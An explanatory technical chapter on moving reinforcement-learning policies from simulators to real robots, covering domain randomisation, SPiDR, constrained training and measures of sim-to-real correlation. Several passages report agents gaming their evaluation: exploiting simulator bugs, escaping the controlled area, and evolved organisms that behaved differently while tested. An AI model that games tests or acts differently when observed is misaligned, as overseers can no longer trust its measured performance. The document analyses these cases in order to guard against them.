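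Some simulators are neural networks trained to predict what happens next. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy inside such a network's imitation of the video game Doom. In some runs, the policy moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. It also found movements that extinguished fireballs as they formed. Similarly, a policy trained in a learned simulator of a warehouse could find a way of driving that makes simulated pedestrians disappear.

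The fault can also lie in the software around the simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II. Rewards rose steadily, but when the researchers watched the agents play, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area that the training software controlled, where the game's own fairly competent program took over and fought for them.

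Both collections contain only cases that surprised someone, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. They probably also miss the less obvious exploits. A box-surfing agent is hard to overlook, but a vehicle that brakes slightly too late because the simulated floor has slightly too much grip appears to drive well. Navigation policies that slid along simulated walls, a case supported by real trials, fall somewhere between these two in how easy they are to notice.

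Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) hypothesise in *The Transferability Approach* that the most efficient solutions in simulation often exploit badly modelled phenomena. An earlier paper, *Crossing the reality gap in evolutionary robotics by promoting transferable controllers* (2010), states the same hypothesis and gives highly dynamic motions as an example.

Mouret and colleagues examined the idea on a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers, scoring each gait by the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Over ten optimisation runs, the best gait covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, so some gaits transferred far better than others.

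To find out why, they ran 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot, and mapped the results. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one that mattered. The high-scoring regions overlapped in one small zone, where many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot. The simulator was therefore good enough to find useful gaits, but choosing the highest simulated score often led to a gait outside that zone. The size of the gap is specific to one simple robot and an older simulator that modelled slipping feet poorly, so it would be a mistake to apply the same threefold discount to a modern walking policy.

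### Hazards that nobody simulated

Dharna and colleagues observe that a simulated environment contains only the behaviour its designers anticipated and chose to include. The designers of a warehouse simulator will think of people crossing an aisle, but may overlook plastic wrap trailing from a pallet and catching in a wheel. The false detection that sent the interceptor after the wrong target was likewise missing from its simulator.

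Testing a policy in the simulator it was trained in can't reveal such omissions, and it can also hide the policy's reliance on accidental patterns. In one case from Lehman and colleagues, researchers wanted simulated animals to learn which items were food and which were poison. The two happened to alternate, so the animals evolved to eat every second item regardless of what it was. They would have scored very well on a test with the same alternation. In a warehouse simulator, the accidental pattern might be that pedestrians always pause before stepping out.

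Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, help to explain why more training in simulation doesn't stop simulated scores from being too high. They divide the gap between training and deployment into two parts, one due to differences between the environments and the other due to how well the algorithm generalises within its training environment. More training episodes tighten their bound on generalisation but don't change the bound on environmental differences. Their experiments used two small grid games, so the support for applying these results to real machines is mainly theoretical.

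Now suppose the vehicle completes a million independent simulated shifts without touching anyone. The team can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate in the simulator is below about 3 in a million. To apply this to the real warehouse, let $q$ be the share of real shifts that contain a hazard missing from the simulator. The real failure rate is then

$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{covered}} + q\,p_{\text{missing}},$$

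where $p_{\text{covered}}$ is the failure rate in shifts of the simulated type and $p_{\text{missing}}$ the rate in the others. Even with perfect physics, the million runs limit only $p_{\text{covered}}$. If one shift in 500 contains a missing hazard and the policy fails in half of those, the real failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, more than 300 times the simulated limit. Another million runs would leave $q$ and $p_{\text{missing}}$ just as unknown. Incident reports and logs from the existing vehicles are a better place to look.

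### Held-out simulators and SPOTA

The most direct remedy for selection bias is to choose a policy on one set of simulators and score it on another set not used in training or selection. If the two sets' errors are unrelated, the policy chosen from the hundred will average the correct score of 80% on the second set. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will average about 86.3%, so half of the inflation will remain.

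Muratore and colleagues built this idea into a training method called SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment).

1. Train a candidate policy on a few randomly drawn simulators, starting with five.
2. Draw new simulators and train a reference policy on them, using the candidate as the starting point. Repeat this until there are 20 reference policies.
3. Run the candidate against each reference policy in the reference's own simulators, with identical starting states and sensor noise. The difference in score estimates what the candidate loses in simulators that were not part of its training.
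4. Resample these differences to obtain an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the average loss. If the bound is above a chosen threshold, start again with more simulators.

The researchers tested SPOTA on two laboratory machines. The ball-balancer tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the cart-pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A policy earns at most 1 point per time step, and simulated runs last up to 2,000 steps on the ball-balancer and 2,500 on the cart-pole.

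| | Ball-balancer | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable loss, in points | 50 | 60 |
| Final bound on the loss | 46.42 | 55.14 |
| Real trials per policy | 40, lasting 4 seconds each | 10, lasting 8 seconds each |
| Result for policies trained on one standard simulator | Failed in all but 2 trials | Failed in every trial |

The policies in the last row had solved both tasks in simulation. Those trained with domain randomisation, including SPOTA's, transferred in most cases without further training. This is good evidence for varying the simulator, but weaker evidence for SPOTA's bound, since policies from another randomisation method, which lacks the bound, also transferred.

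The cart-pole results also show that some of the reality gap remains when policies are tested on held-out simulators. All policies had a larger gap on the cart-pole, which Muratore and colleagues attribute to unmodelled effects such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. They acknowledge that their estimate assumes the real system lies within the range of the simulated ones, which nobody can guarantee. The bound also covers only lost reward, so safety violations would need a separate bound. The method takes a lot of computation, because every round involves training 21 policies.

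Held-out simulators become less useful with repeated use. If a team tests fifty policies on them and keeps the best, it is using them for selection, so the best policy's score will tend to be too high. Lehman and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which Charles Ofria tested simulated organisms in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than their parents. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, so the organisms evolved to recognise them and stop reproducing during the test, then reproduced quickly again outside it.

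### A second physics engine

Held-out simulators usually run on the same physics engine, the program that computes motion and contact, so they share its bugs. Running the chosen policy in a different engine is an easy way to catch some of them. A jump that depends on one engine's collision bug, for example, will probably fail in another. Muratore and colleagues report in their review that they saw notable differences when they moved a policy between the engines Vortex and Bullet, even though both simulated only rigid bodies. Such differences typically come from the friction and contact models and the numerical solvers.

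Engines also share weaknesses. The review describes a comparison of five engines with a real robot, in which the engines modelled the robot's own motion accurately but did worse when it interacted dynamically with objects. The review warns that such comparisons date quickly, but agreement between two engines on a grasp probably still deserves less trust than agreement on a movement through empty space. The same team will also tend to give both engines the same wrong floor friction and the same incomplete list of hazards. Disagreement between the engines shows where a real measurement would be most useful, though not which engine is right.

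### Searching for failures

Adversarial scenario search uses selection to find situations where the policy fails. An algorithm varies the conditions, such as when and where a person steps into the aisle, and keeps the variations that bring the vehicle closest to a collision. It can find rare combinations that a million random runs would miss. Feldt's accident with the overflowing force led to early work on using evolutionary search to test software.

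The search can only combine elements that the simulator already has, so it will never produce the trailing plastic wrap. It also doesn't give a failure rate, because it targets unusual conditions. Some of the failures it finds will come from simulator faults, and others will be unavoidable, such as hitting a person who appears ten centimetres in front of a moving vehicle.

PAIRED, a method from 2020, is designed to rule out impossible tasks by rewarding the search algorithm for finding conditions in which one policy fails and a second succeeds. Dharna and colleagues report that when PAIRED's developers applied it to simulated robot joints, the search algorithm appeared to distinguish between the two policies, applying stronger forces to one and making the task easier for the other. Its score rose, but the training did not work. The developers never fully established how it distinguished the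 policies. Because a search algorithm can exploit its own scoring rule in this way, someone needs to look at the scenarios it returns.

Held-out simulators, second engines and scenario searches all test policies only in simulation. Mouret and colleagues instead added about ten real trials to the optimisation. Every 20 generations, they tested the most unusual gait on the robot and used the results to predict how well the simulator would match reality for untested gaits. The algorithm then looked for gaits with both a long simulated distance and a good predicted match. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and on the robot. They did better on the robot than those from any other method in the comparison, though they fell short of the best possible gait. This method runs unfinished policies on the real machine, which is acceptable for a small walking robot, but a warehouse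 vehicle would need an empty aisle and an independent brake.

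## Training the policy to tolerate simulator error

Tests in held-out simulators and second engines catch policies that rely on a simulator's faults, but only after training. Developers can also change the training to make such policies less likely. They can fit the simulator to measurements, train across many simulators, train against the worst simulator in a set, or limit a safety cost during training. Most projects combine several of these methods, but none of the methods measures how often the finished policy fails on the real machine.

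### Fitting the simulator to real data

System identification means choosing the simulator's physical values so that its predictions match recordings from the real machine. The engineer sends the machine a series of commands, records the resulting states, and searches for the values $\xi$ that give the smallest prediction error:

$$\hat\xi = \arg\min_{\xi}\sum_{t}\left\|\,s_{t+1}^{\text{real}} - f_\xi\big(s_t^{\text{real}}, a_t\big)\right\|^2 ,$$

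where $f_\xi$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state. Muratore and colleagues trace this in their review to robot researchers of the 1980s, who used linear regression. The fitted values sometimes turned out to be physically implausible, and later methods guard against that. Some newer methods add a neural network that learns whatever error remains.

A simulator can fit the recorded data for the wrong reason. Suppose the warehouse floor is clean, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, but the brakes respond 0.1 seconds late, and the simulator has no brake delay. From 2 metres per second, the real vehicle stops in 0.61 metres. The simulator can be fitted to match this distance exactly by lowering its friction coefficient to about 0.34. But at 1 metre per second, the fitted simulator predicts a stop in 0.15 metres, and the real vehicle needs 0.20. Recordings at several speeds would have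 revealed the mistake.

System identification therefore supports predictions for manoeuvres close to the recorded ones but provides little evidence about others. It can also estimate the uncertainty of each fitted value, which is a sensible starting point for the next method.

### Training across many simulators

With domain randomisation, the developer doesn't rely on a single value for friction or delay.

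1. Choose the parameters to vary, such as friction, load, motor delay and sensor noise, and a range for each.
2. Draw a value for every parameter at the start of each simulated run, and usually keep it for the whole run.
3. Train the policy to earn the highest average reward over all runs.

Most algorithms draw each parameter independently. This is simple, but it misses combinations that occur in reality, such as a weak battery and slow motors on a cold morning.

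The average in the third step gives weak protection. Suppose the developer trains the policy in 1,000 simulators with a limit of 0.001 contacts per shift. The vehicle never touches anyone in 999 of them, but in the last, which has an oily floor, it touches someone once per shift. The average is 0.001, so the policy passes. If the real floor is oily like the one in that last simulator, the real contact rate is 1,000 times the limit.

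As and colleagues prove that plain randomisation can fail even if every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. In their example, a policy chooses once between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that earns reward and incurs safety cost forever. With one choice of numbers, the bolder action leads there 55% of the time in every simulator and 60% in reality, while the more cautious action leads there 50% of the time in every simulator and 55% in reality. If the cost limit corresponds to 55%, training picks the bolder action because it earns more and just meets the limit. On the real system, the bolder action breaks the limit, while the cautious one would have met it.

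More general theory exists but doesn't yet fit most robots. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that, to its researchers' knowledge, all bounds for randomisation assume a finite set of actions. Setting a steering angle doesn't meet this assumption, because the angle can take any value in a range.

### Training against the worst simulator

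Robust training replaces the average with the worst case. The developer defines a set of simulators $\Xi$ and requires

$$\max_{\xi\in\Xi} C_\xi(\pi)\le \ell ,$$

where $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected safety cost of policy $\pi$ in simulator $\xi$. This rules out the policy that is safe on 999 floors. If the set covers friction from 0.3 to 0.7, the vehicle must start full braking 0.68 metres before a person, because that is its stopping distance at 0.3.

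The simulator in which a policy is least safe may differ from the one in which it earns the least reward. For example, a slippery floor causes collisions, while a heavy load delays deliveries. These methods also, according to As and colleagues, usually require large changes to existing training software, which has limited their use. In a related approach, a second learner applies disturbances to make the policy fail. Muratore and colleagues warn that a second learner with unrestricted power can always create situations in which no policy could succeed. Training results are sensitive to which restriction the developer chooses.

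### Limiting the safety cost during training

Constrained training enforces the cost limit while the policy learns. A common method gives safety cost a price $w$ and adjusts it after each estimate $\hat C$ of the policy's cost:

$$w \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; w + \eta\,(\hat C - \ell)\big).$$

The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is under it, at a rate set by the step size $\eta$. The developer chooses the limit instead of guessing how much a collision should count against a delivery.

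Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, show how hard it is to guess the right fixed penalty. They trained a small four-rotor drone to fly between cylindrical obstacles and compared fixed penalties with an adjustable one in 10,240 simulated scenarios. A simulated drone could pass through an obstacle and still reach its goal.

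| Price of safety cost | Reached the goal | Entered an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 100% | 99.23% |
| Fixed at 16 | 67.9% | 8.66% |
| Fixed at 32 | 19.4% | 0.29% |
| Adjusted during training | 100% | 0.44% |

Fixed penalties can work. An earlier method with a different fixed penalty reached every goal without collisions, though it flew less efficiently. When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of obstacles and moved them closer together, the earlier method's success rate fell to 58.3%, while their own policy still reached 99.0% of its goals.

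The definition of the cost matters as much as the limit. Many methods add up the cost over a whole run, so a long flight near an obstacle can score as badly as a brief collision. Tan and colleagues tested how well such totals separate colliding from collision-free flights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The total scored 0.697, while their own measure, which depends mostly on the worst moments of the flight, scored 0.998.

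All of this concerns simulated cost, so an error in the simulator can still hide a real violation.

### SPiDR: a penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues developed, combines domain randomisation with constrained training and adds a correction for the reality gap. It starts from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_r(\pi)\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,C_\xi(\pi)}_{\text{average simulated cost}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(\xi,\text{real})\big]}_{\text{allowance for simulator error}} .$$

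$D$ is the distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy visits in simulation. $L$ measures how sharply future safety cost can change when the state changes slightly, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $D$ depends on the size of the errors, unlike the overlap measure in the earlier worst-case bound.

Nobody can calculate $D$ without real data. SPiDR therefore uses disagreement among simulators as a substitute.

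1. Draw many simulators, as in ordinary domain randomisation, and run the policy in each.
2. At every step, apply the policy's action from the same state in $n$ further simulators with different parameters.
3. Measure how widely their predicted next states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ spread, by adding up the variance of each component: $v(s,a)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j})$.
4. Replace the safety cost $c(s,a)$ with $c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution.
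5. Train with any constrained method so that this higher cost stays under the original limit.

Three simulators of the warehouse vehicle, with friction of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, predict speeds of 1.71, 1.51 and 1.31 metres per second after a tenth of a second of full braking from 2 metres per second. After gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared, all three predict 1.90 metres per second. Only full braking therefore incurs a penalty, so the policy learns to brake earlier and more softly. This doesn't require an estimate of the real friction, because the policy avoids manoeuvres whose result depends on it.

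The extra computation is modest. In three simulated walking tasks, eight additional simulators were enough to keep the policy within its limit, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly. In a further test by As and colleagues, SPiDR met the cost limit in all six simulated tasks whose test physics differed from the training physics, while plain randomisation failed in all six.

The real tests used the race car and four-legged robot described earlier. Leaving its area or hitting an obstacle counted against the car's safety limit, and harder impacts counted more. For the robot, a Unitree Go1, a joint entering the outer part of its range, where the legs can strike each other, counted against the limit. "Safe" on the Go1 therefore meant protecting the robot's own hardware. SPiDR met the limit and, on the car, earned more reward than plain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot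 the target. Under RAMU, a rival robust method, the Go1 followed commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, though RAMU's policies had been trained without randomisation.

Two simpler remedies, randomising over a wider range and setting a stricter limit during training, both failed. In a simulated version of the race car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9, and plain randomisation still broke the limit. A likely reason is that the training simulator left out the forces between tyre and ground, which varying the throttle parameter cannot make up for. On the real car, a stricter training limit lowered the cost, but not enough, even when the limit was zero. The training algorithm also struggled to meet such a strict limit.

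The weight $\lambda$ is hard to set in practice. As and colleagues recommend starting with a penalty about as large as the safety cost itself, then running the policy on the real machine and lowering the weight until the real cost is close to the limit. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the initial weight is large enough. But choosing a large enough weight takes prior knowledge of how accurate the simulator is, and lowering it until the policy only just passes a handful of trials removes most of the safety margin.

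### When the real system is outside the assumed range

The proof behind SPiDR's disagreement penalty assumes that the real system is close to the mixture of randomised simulators in every state and for every action. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. This divergence is infinite if the real machine can do something that has zero probability in every simulator. For example, if every simulated wheel turns freely, plastic wrap that jams a real wheel breaks the assumption.

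Disagreement between simulators also can't reveal an error they all share. In As and colleagues' own example of failed randomisation, every simulator gives the same wrong probabilities, so comparing them would not show the error.

The same limit applies to every method in this section. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points out that robust training and its relatives require the developer to commit to a set of possible environments in advance. Suppose the vehicle has trained against the worst case for floor friction between 0.3 and 0.7, and now meets a wet patch with friction of 0.2. Its safety guarantee is mathematically correct but doesn't cover friction below 0.3. The vehicle starts braking 0.68 metres before a person, needs 1.02 metres to stop, and hits them at about 1.2 metres per second.

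Tangri and Calliess also object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the individual policy it produces. That policy still needs its own test. Tangri and Calliess use SPiDR as a comparison method for such a test.

### The cost of a wide range

Widening the friction range until it is certain to include the real value would make the vehicle too cautious. At a friction of 0.05, roughly that of wet ice, the vehicle needs 4.1 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If the range extended that low, the vehicle would have to drive very slowly through any aisle with people in it, even on the dry floor where it spends nearly all its time.

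Wide ranges also make learning harder. Curcio and colleagues warn that a wide range can add scenarios that no policy can solve, which makes training less stable and the policy worse. In SPiDR, a wider range increases the penalty because more varied simulators disagree more. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, states that the penalty can become too conservative and hinder learning when the range is large.

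One remedy is to start with narrow parameter ranges and widen them as the policy improves. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic version, which OpenAI used to train a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. This method widens each parameter's range until the policy's score drops too far. The developer does not have to set the ranges by hand, but the final ranges reflect what the policy can handle, which may be narrower than the conditions it will meet in the real system.

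The alternative is to narrow the range by updating it as recordings from the real machine come in. Muratore and colleagues report that this usually gives better real performance than a fixed range. But it requires runs on the real machine, with all their risks, and the narrower range will be wrong if the floor changes after the last recording.

### Policies that transferred well

Transfer can succeed despite these limits. Randomisation predates deep learning. In 1995, Nick Jakobi and colleagues added noise to simulated sensors and motors, and Muratore and colleagues call the result arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. In 2018, Jie Tan's team trained gaits for a four-legged robot by measuring the machine carefully, randomising what remained uncertain and applying random pushes. A year later, Molchanov's team trained drone policies that worked on several physically different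 drones. The legged-robot results of Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) and the champion-level drone racing of Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) are now standard examples of what reinforcement learning can do on real machines. They are evidence of skill, but a racing drone can win while taking risks that would be unacceptable near bystanders.

More recent work, such as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), builds safety limits into such training. The team trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly among moving obstacles. At each update, if the change proposed by a standard learning method is incompatible with the safety limit, their algorithm substitutes the closest compatible change. The simulators varied friction, external pushes and sensor errors for the humanoid, and thrust, drag and delays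 for the drone.

In simulation, the policies broke their safety limits much less often than policies trained with the standard method and earned similar rewards. On the squatting task, the standard method did about as well with a suitable safety penalty, but the right size of penalty depended heavily on the task. The policies then ran on the real humanoid and drone with no further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles. Mestres and colleagues don't report the number of hardware trials or a real failure rate, so the results are good evidence that the policies can work but little evidence of how often they fail.

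The word "probabilistically" in the title also needs care. The aim is to keep the chance of any unsafe moment in a ten-second run below a level $\delta$, which is 10% for the humanoid. Without discounting, this follows from a simple rule: if the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most 0.1, the chance of one or more is at most 10%. But the experiments discounted later steps, which weakens the guarantee to

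$$P(\text{any unsafe step}) \;\le\; \delta\cdot\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{-t} .$$

With 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is about 3, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose and that the experiments don't meet some of the theory's conditions, including the required number of simulated runs. The theory also considers only the training environment, so it has no term for the reality gap.

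### A safety margin from a second simulator

Tan and colleagues moved their trained drone policy to Gazebo, a simulator with more detailed physics and the flight-control software of a real drone, and flew 100 routes. The mean deepest incursion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 millimetres in the training simulator to 18.8 in Gazebo, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. To allow for some of the remaining error, they propose making the obstacles correspondingly larger during training, so that a policy that cuts a corner still misses the real object.

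The margin should be based on the worst case. On the real drone, ten of the same routes produced no incursions, but a longer circuit of 12 legs produced one of 8 centimetres. A margin of 97.1 millimetres would have covered it, but one of 18.8 would not. Even the larger margin could be exceeded. If future flights resemble the 100 in Gazebo, about one in 100 will exceed the worst incursion seen so far. Tan and colleagues measure clearance from the drone's centre of mass, so the margin has to be added to the distance from the centre to the rotor tips.

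The margin also takes up space: 97 millimetres on each side would narrow the real circuit's tightest corridor, which was 1.01 metres wide, by almost a fifth. Because the second simulator has errors of its own, the margin should be tested in real flights before anyone relies on it. The drone also still needs a safety filter for obstacles that neither simulator contained.

### Reading the claim "trained to be robust"

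A reviewer can begin by asking what the policy is robust to. A useful answer lists every randomised parameter with its range and the reason for that range, such as "friction from 0.3 to 0.7, because we measured 0.35 to 0.6 at forty places in the building". Someone can check that claim, whereas "extensive domain randomisation" is too vague to check. The reviewer should also compare the list with the known sources of simulator error, since a developer may have varied friction widely but left out brake delay.

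A policy that meets the safety limit on average may still violate it in some simulators, so the results for each simulator need checking. A developer who kept those results can identify the conditions that produced the worst ones, which an average would not reveal. If a vehicle collides only when friction is low and the load is heavy, for example, the operator can forbid heavy loads on wet days.

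If the claim relies on a theorem, the reviewer needs the theorem's assumptions and the settings used in training. Putting the real discount factor and run length into the formula takes a few minutes and may show, as with the humanoid, that the guaranteed limit on the failure rate is above 100%. For a method like SPiDR, the developer should also disclose how they chose the penalty weight and how many real trials they used to choose it, because those trials can't also count as independent evidence that the policy is safe.

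## Testing whether simulated scores predict real ones

Engineers can test whether simulated scores predict real ones by running several policies both in the simulator and on the real machine, then comparing the scores. Both tests have to use the same starting positions, goals, time limits and definition of success. Otherwise, a gap between the scores could come partly from differences between the tests rather than from the simulator's errors.

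The policies may be unsafe, so the real trials need the same empty aisle and independent brake as before. The warehouse team learns from these trials whether it can use the simulator to compare the next fifty policies.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose the team tests four policies and records the share of deliveries that each completes.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated rank | Real rank |
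|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% | 1 | 3 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 90% | 80% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 70% | 50% | 4 | 4 |

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation coefficient. With $x_i$ for the simulated score of policy $i$, $y_i$ for its real score, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}} .$$

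The correlation coefficient is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) called it the sim-to-real correlation coefficient when it compares simulated with real scores. For the four policies it is fairly high, at 0.83, even though A, which scores best in simulation, is only third best in reality. Most of the correlation comes from D, which scores badly in both. The correlation for the other three policies is −0.54.

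Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the policies. If $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks, $n$ is the number of policies and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Here the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$. This gives a fairer picture of the simulator, but it counts swapping two policies that differ by one point in real score as much as swapping two that differ by forty.

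Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, find every other policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and note the largest real difference among those pairs. Then average over the policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|y_i-y_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\big].$$

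The simulator ranks A above B and C, but in reality B scores 15 points higher than A, and C scores 10 points higher than A. The largest violations are 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.10 for C and 0 for D, and averaging these gives an MMRV of 0.10. A lower MMRV is better, and 0 means that every pair is in the right order.

### Nine navigation policies in a scanned laboratory

Kadian and colleagues tested whether the navigation policy that performs best in simulation also performs best on a real robot. They trained nine policies in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, to steer a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot to a given point. The policies differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. They then scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into Habitat.

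Each policy drove five routes through each arrangement, three times in simulation and three times in reality, for a total of 405 simulated and 405 real runs. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 200 steps. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation was higher, at 0.603, for a second score that gives a successful run less credit the longer its route.

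One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. The path-length score counted only the straight line between the start and end of the step, even if that line passed through the wall. The policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding. The real robot's bump sensors made it stop at first contact, and Kadian and colleagues report that such policies failed disastrously on it.

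The researchers then tuned the simulator used for testing, without changing the policies. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the setting with the highest correlation. That setting had no sliding and no movement error.

| | Contest settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path-length scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
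| Pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Largest real difference within such a pair | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| MMRV | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The last three rows use the path-length score, and the last two follow from the scores that Kadian and colleagues list for each policy. The tuned simulator still made mistakes, but smaller ones. The path-length results suggest a more modest improvement than the rise from 0.18 to 0.844 that Kadian and colleagues emphasise. The policy that performed best in reality also came first in simulation under both settings, though it led by only 0.01 under the contest settings.

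Setting movement error to zero improved the predictions, even though real robots move imprecisely and the error model came from measurements of this type of robot. Kadian and colleagues conclude that the model may not have matched their conditions. Adding a realistic-looking effect to a simulator can therefore make its predictions worse. Small defects in the scan also mattered. Deleting 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces reduced the correlation by 23%.

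The correlation of 0.844 is probably higher than it would be for new policies. The researchers chose the best of 22 simulator settings and scored it on the same nine policies, which is a form of the simulation optimisation bias described earlier. A fairer test would tune the simulator on some policies and measure the correlation on others. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only nine policies. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844, and −0.55 to 0.75 for 0.18. The evidence for wall-sliding doesn't depend on these estimates, since the researchers could see it in the robot's simulated path.

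### Simulators for robot arms

Many recent robot arms run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train these models on recordings of real robots and use simulation only for testing, because real tests are slow. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoEval* that one thorough evaluation of such a model took more than 2,500 real runs and 100 hours of human labour.

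Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a simulator that approximates the real scene rather than copying it exactly. It pastes a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, adjusts the colours of the objects and the arm, and fits the arm's controller to recorded movements. On three tasks with a Google robot, the simulated scores of six policies had an average correlation of 0.924 with their real scores. A common shortcut, which measures how closely a policy reproduces recorded human actions, had a correlation of only 0.308.

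Li and colleagues also used SIMPLER to predict a result before testing it on the real robot. In simulation, one policy was far more sensitive than another to the colour and texture of the arm. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, that policy's performance also fell more than the other's. A successful prediction is better evidence than a good fit to existing results, because nobody could have tuned the simulator to match results they didn't yet have.

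SIMPLER's pasted background works only with a fixed camera, but many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's moving wrist. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead reconstruct the whole scene in three dimensions from a two- to five-minute video. They built copies of six real scenes at two universities and ran each policy 20 times in reality and 50 times in simulation per scene. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene.

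Before getting these results, Jain and colleagues briefly trained every policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from scenes and tasks that were not part of the test. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably. To find out why, they tested one policy with combinations of real and simulated images and movement. Its performance did not drop with real images and simulated movement, but it dropped by about 25% with simulated images and real movement. For these simple tasks with rigid objects, the simulator's images were a bigger problem than its physics.

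Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, built a competing system that also reconstructs scenes from video. They tested policies without any extra training in either simulator, and PolaRiS's correlation was more than 0.59 lower than their own system's 0.911. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' earlier finding that PolaRiS needs this extra training. The claim "PolaRiS has a correlation of 0.9" is therefore incomplete, because the correlation depends on the test procedure as well as the simulator.

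The broadest comparison so far is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). It covers five recent policies, nine tabletop tasks and three simulators, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, object positions, instruction wording, or the objects themselves, and ranked the policies separately under each type of change.

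| Study | Simulator | Policies | Average correlation ($r$) | MMRV | Extra training on simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SIMPLER | 6 | 0.924 | 0.056 | No |
| Jain and colleagues | PolaRiS | 4 types | 0.9 | Not given as an average | Yes |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | SimFoundry | 5 types | 0.911 | 0.018 | No |
| *A Practical Recipe* | REALM | 5 | 0.785 | 0.030 | Only for newly built tasks |
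| *A Practical Recipe* | VLA-Arena | 5 | 0.725 | 0.060 | Only for newly built tasks |
| *A Practical Recipe* | SIMPLER | 5 | 0.402 | 0.128 | Only for newly built tasks |

The averages hide large differences between test conditions. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the wording of the instructions changed, but its rank correlation with the real results was 0 when the lighting and image quality changed. A warehouse simulator could rank policies well in daylight but give no useful ranking at night.

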